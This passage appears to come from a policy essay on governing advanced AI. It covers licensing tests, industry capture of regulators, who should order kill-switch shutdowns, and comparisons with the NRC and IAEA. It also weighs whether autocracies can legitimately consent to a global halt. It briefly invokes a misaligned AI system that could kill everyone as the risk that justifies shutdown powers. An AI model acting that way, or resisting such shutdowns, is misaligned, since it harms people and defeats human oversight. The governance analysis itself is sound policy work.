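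The evidence on whether licences improve safety is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which the quality of care rose after governments licensed previously unregulated health occupations, and others in which stricter requirements brought diminishing returns. These are weak analogies, since an AI model can be copied to a server abroad, but they suggest starting with a few demanding tests for the most dangerous abilities instead of a long list. The licence could also specify which changes require new tests, such as additional training, access to new tools or weaker safeguards.

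### Capture by the industry

Guha and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, warn that licensing can keep competitors out. They cite the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion.

Other experts expect companies to push for weak rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues at RAND and Harvard, draws on 17 anonymous interviews from early 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, so sound advice from a company wouldn't count.

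| Channel of influence | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those doubted that regulatory barriers mattered when a training run already cost billions. Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured US policy yet.

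The counts show what worried these experts, which may differ from what influences officials. The researchers chose the interviewees partly for convenience, and no country in the study was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so none of them could describe the capture of a working licensing agency. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead examined news articles about large AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show companies trying to influence officials, but they are weaker evidence of whether a rule changed as a result.

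The two fears are compatible. A leading company could want a licence test that its own models pass easily and its rivals' models fail. Publishing the agency's reasons would help expose such favouritism, but not agenda-setting, which happens earlier, when officials decide what to test. If a company persuades them that safety means polite answers, the agency can apply the test fairly and still never check whether models can hack.

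Outsiders therefore need to help write the criteria. Guha and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes public comments and holds hearings when it licenses a reactor, which they say is rare among licensing systems. Companies would dominate an AI hearing if they employed most of the experts. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and finding independent funding for AI research. Both measures would produce experts who could contradict a company's engineers at a hearing.

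### Who should order a shutdown?

Klaassen and Frazier write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the company that owns a model to control the kill switch, not any government (FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026)). The company can act fastest and usually knows most. But it would be judging its own conduct, and OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cabinet secretary would decide whether to order a shutdown and would also hear the company's first objection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown today is through the courts. A judge is independent but has to wait for somebody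 to bring the evidence.

These roles fit together if the law assigns them in order. The company should be required to stop a system that meets the published criteria, without waiting for an order. If the company doesn't, a technical agency presents the evidence to an official outside the agency, who can order a halt for up to seven days. After that, a judge decides whether the halt continues. In an extreme emergency, the agency's head could give the first order alone, but the outside official would have to review it within the same seven days.

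The order should stop only what is necessary to remove the danger, perhaps one tool or one version of a model. An order to cut off a named user should still go to a judge first, and a duty judge could usually hear the request by telephone.

### Nuclear regulators and an AI agency

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification.

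| Condition | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | IAEA | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Met: acts of 1954 and 1974 | Met: its statute and agreements with states | Not yet: no treaty |
| Published criteria | Met: detailed reactor rules | Partly: model agreements are public, but inspection plans for each country are not | Planned: international standards |
| Reasons given | Met: published safety evaluations | Partly: a public yearly statement, with details mainly for governments | Open |
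| Accuser separate from judge | Partly: a licensing board hears disputes, but the commission hears appeals and directs the staff | Met: inspectors report, and a board of 35 governments decides | Partly: it would assess and certify, but states would impose penalties |
| Independent review | Partly: courts can overturn a licence, but only parties to the case may sue | Weak: arbitration excludes the board's findings on diversion | Open |
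| Removable officials | Partly: the law allows dismissal for cause, but the president fired a commissioner in 2025 without giving one | Partly: governments choose a director for a four-year term | Open |
| Rules that bind the state | Partly: a federal power company needs licences, but naval reactors don't | Not met: five nuclear-armed states need not accept inspections | Not met: civilian AI only |

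The commission does best, partly because Congress learned from an earlier mistake. Its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. An AI agency responsible for both winning a technology race and licensing the companies competing in it would repeat that mistake.

The 2025 dismissal shows that the sixth condition can be abused too. Officials must be removable to be accountable, but if one person can remove them at will, they may be afraid to refuse that person. Requiring a stated cause for removal helps only if a court will enforce the requirement.

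The IAEA system separates accuser from judge more than the commission does. In Iran's case, the inspectors reported first, the IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its agreement, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006. But the council's five permanent members, who each have a veto, are the same five nuclear-armed states that need not accept inspections. Many governments accept this inequality because they would rather have five nuclear-armed states than thirty. Such inequality would be harder to justify for AI if the exempt states were also the ones most likely to build the dangerous system.

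The AI organisation's founders would still have to decide the entries left open. Excluding military AI might persuade more states to join, but it would leave the same gap that makes security exemptions dangerous. If the organisation's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, that exclusion should be the first part of the design to change.

### Can states without free elections consent to a halt?

A worldwide halt would need China's agreement, and probably Russia's. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Autocratic governments can sign a treaty, but it is less clear whom they represent.

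One answer is that the consent of the governments that sign is enough. International law makes a treaty void if one state forced another to sign it, but doesn't require the signatories to have held free elections. The Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties on that basis. A government that controls its country's data centres is also the only body that can promise to close them. Raz's account also supports this answer, because a halt could serve people who never voted for it. They too would die if a misaligned system killed everyone, and if their government didn't sign, it would carry on building AI without asking them either.

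Buchanan and Keohane give the opposite answer. A government that systematically violates its people's rights has no legitimacy, so it can't confer any on a global institution by signing. They rely on the consent of democratic states instead. If an unelected government signed, the halt would still be more effective, which counts towards comparative benefit, but that government's citizens would be subject to an authority that neither they nor anyone answerable to them had accepted.

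If only democracies' consent confers legitimacy, as the second answer holds, governments representing just 28 per cent of humanity could approve a halt for everyone. Even those governments might not have consulted their people, because a president can sometimes make an international agreement without a legislative vote.

The disagreement matters less if the treaty places few demands on ordinary people. An unelected government's consent can reasonably commit its own laboratories and the large companies it already controls, but it can't justify new powers over people who had no say. A treaty that closes chip factories and lets foreign inspectors into data centres mostly binds those laboratories and companies. A treaty that requires each government to track researchers and monitor their computers would give a dictatorship an international justification for surveillance it may already want, and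 would probably fail the test of minimal moral acceptability there.

A halt that includes such states should therefore rely as far as possible on controlling factories, chips and large data centres. If it also needs controls on research, the treaty could limit them to listed institutions and let an international panel hear complaints from individual scientists. A government that refused to let its scientists complain would still have to close its data centres, but the other members should not help it identify the people it wanted to watch.
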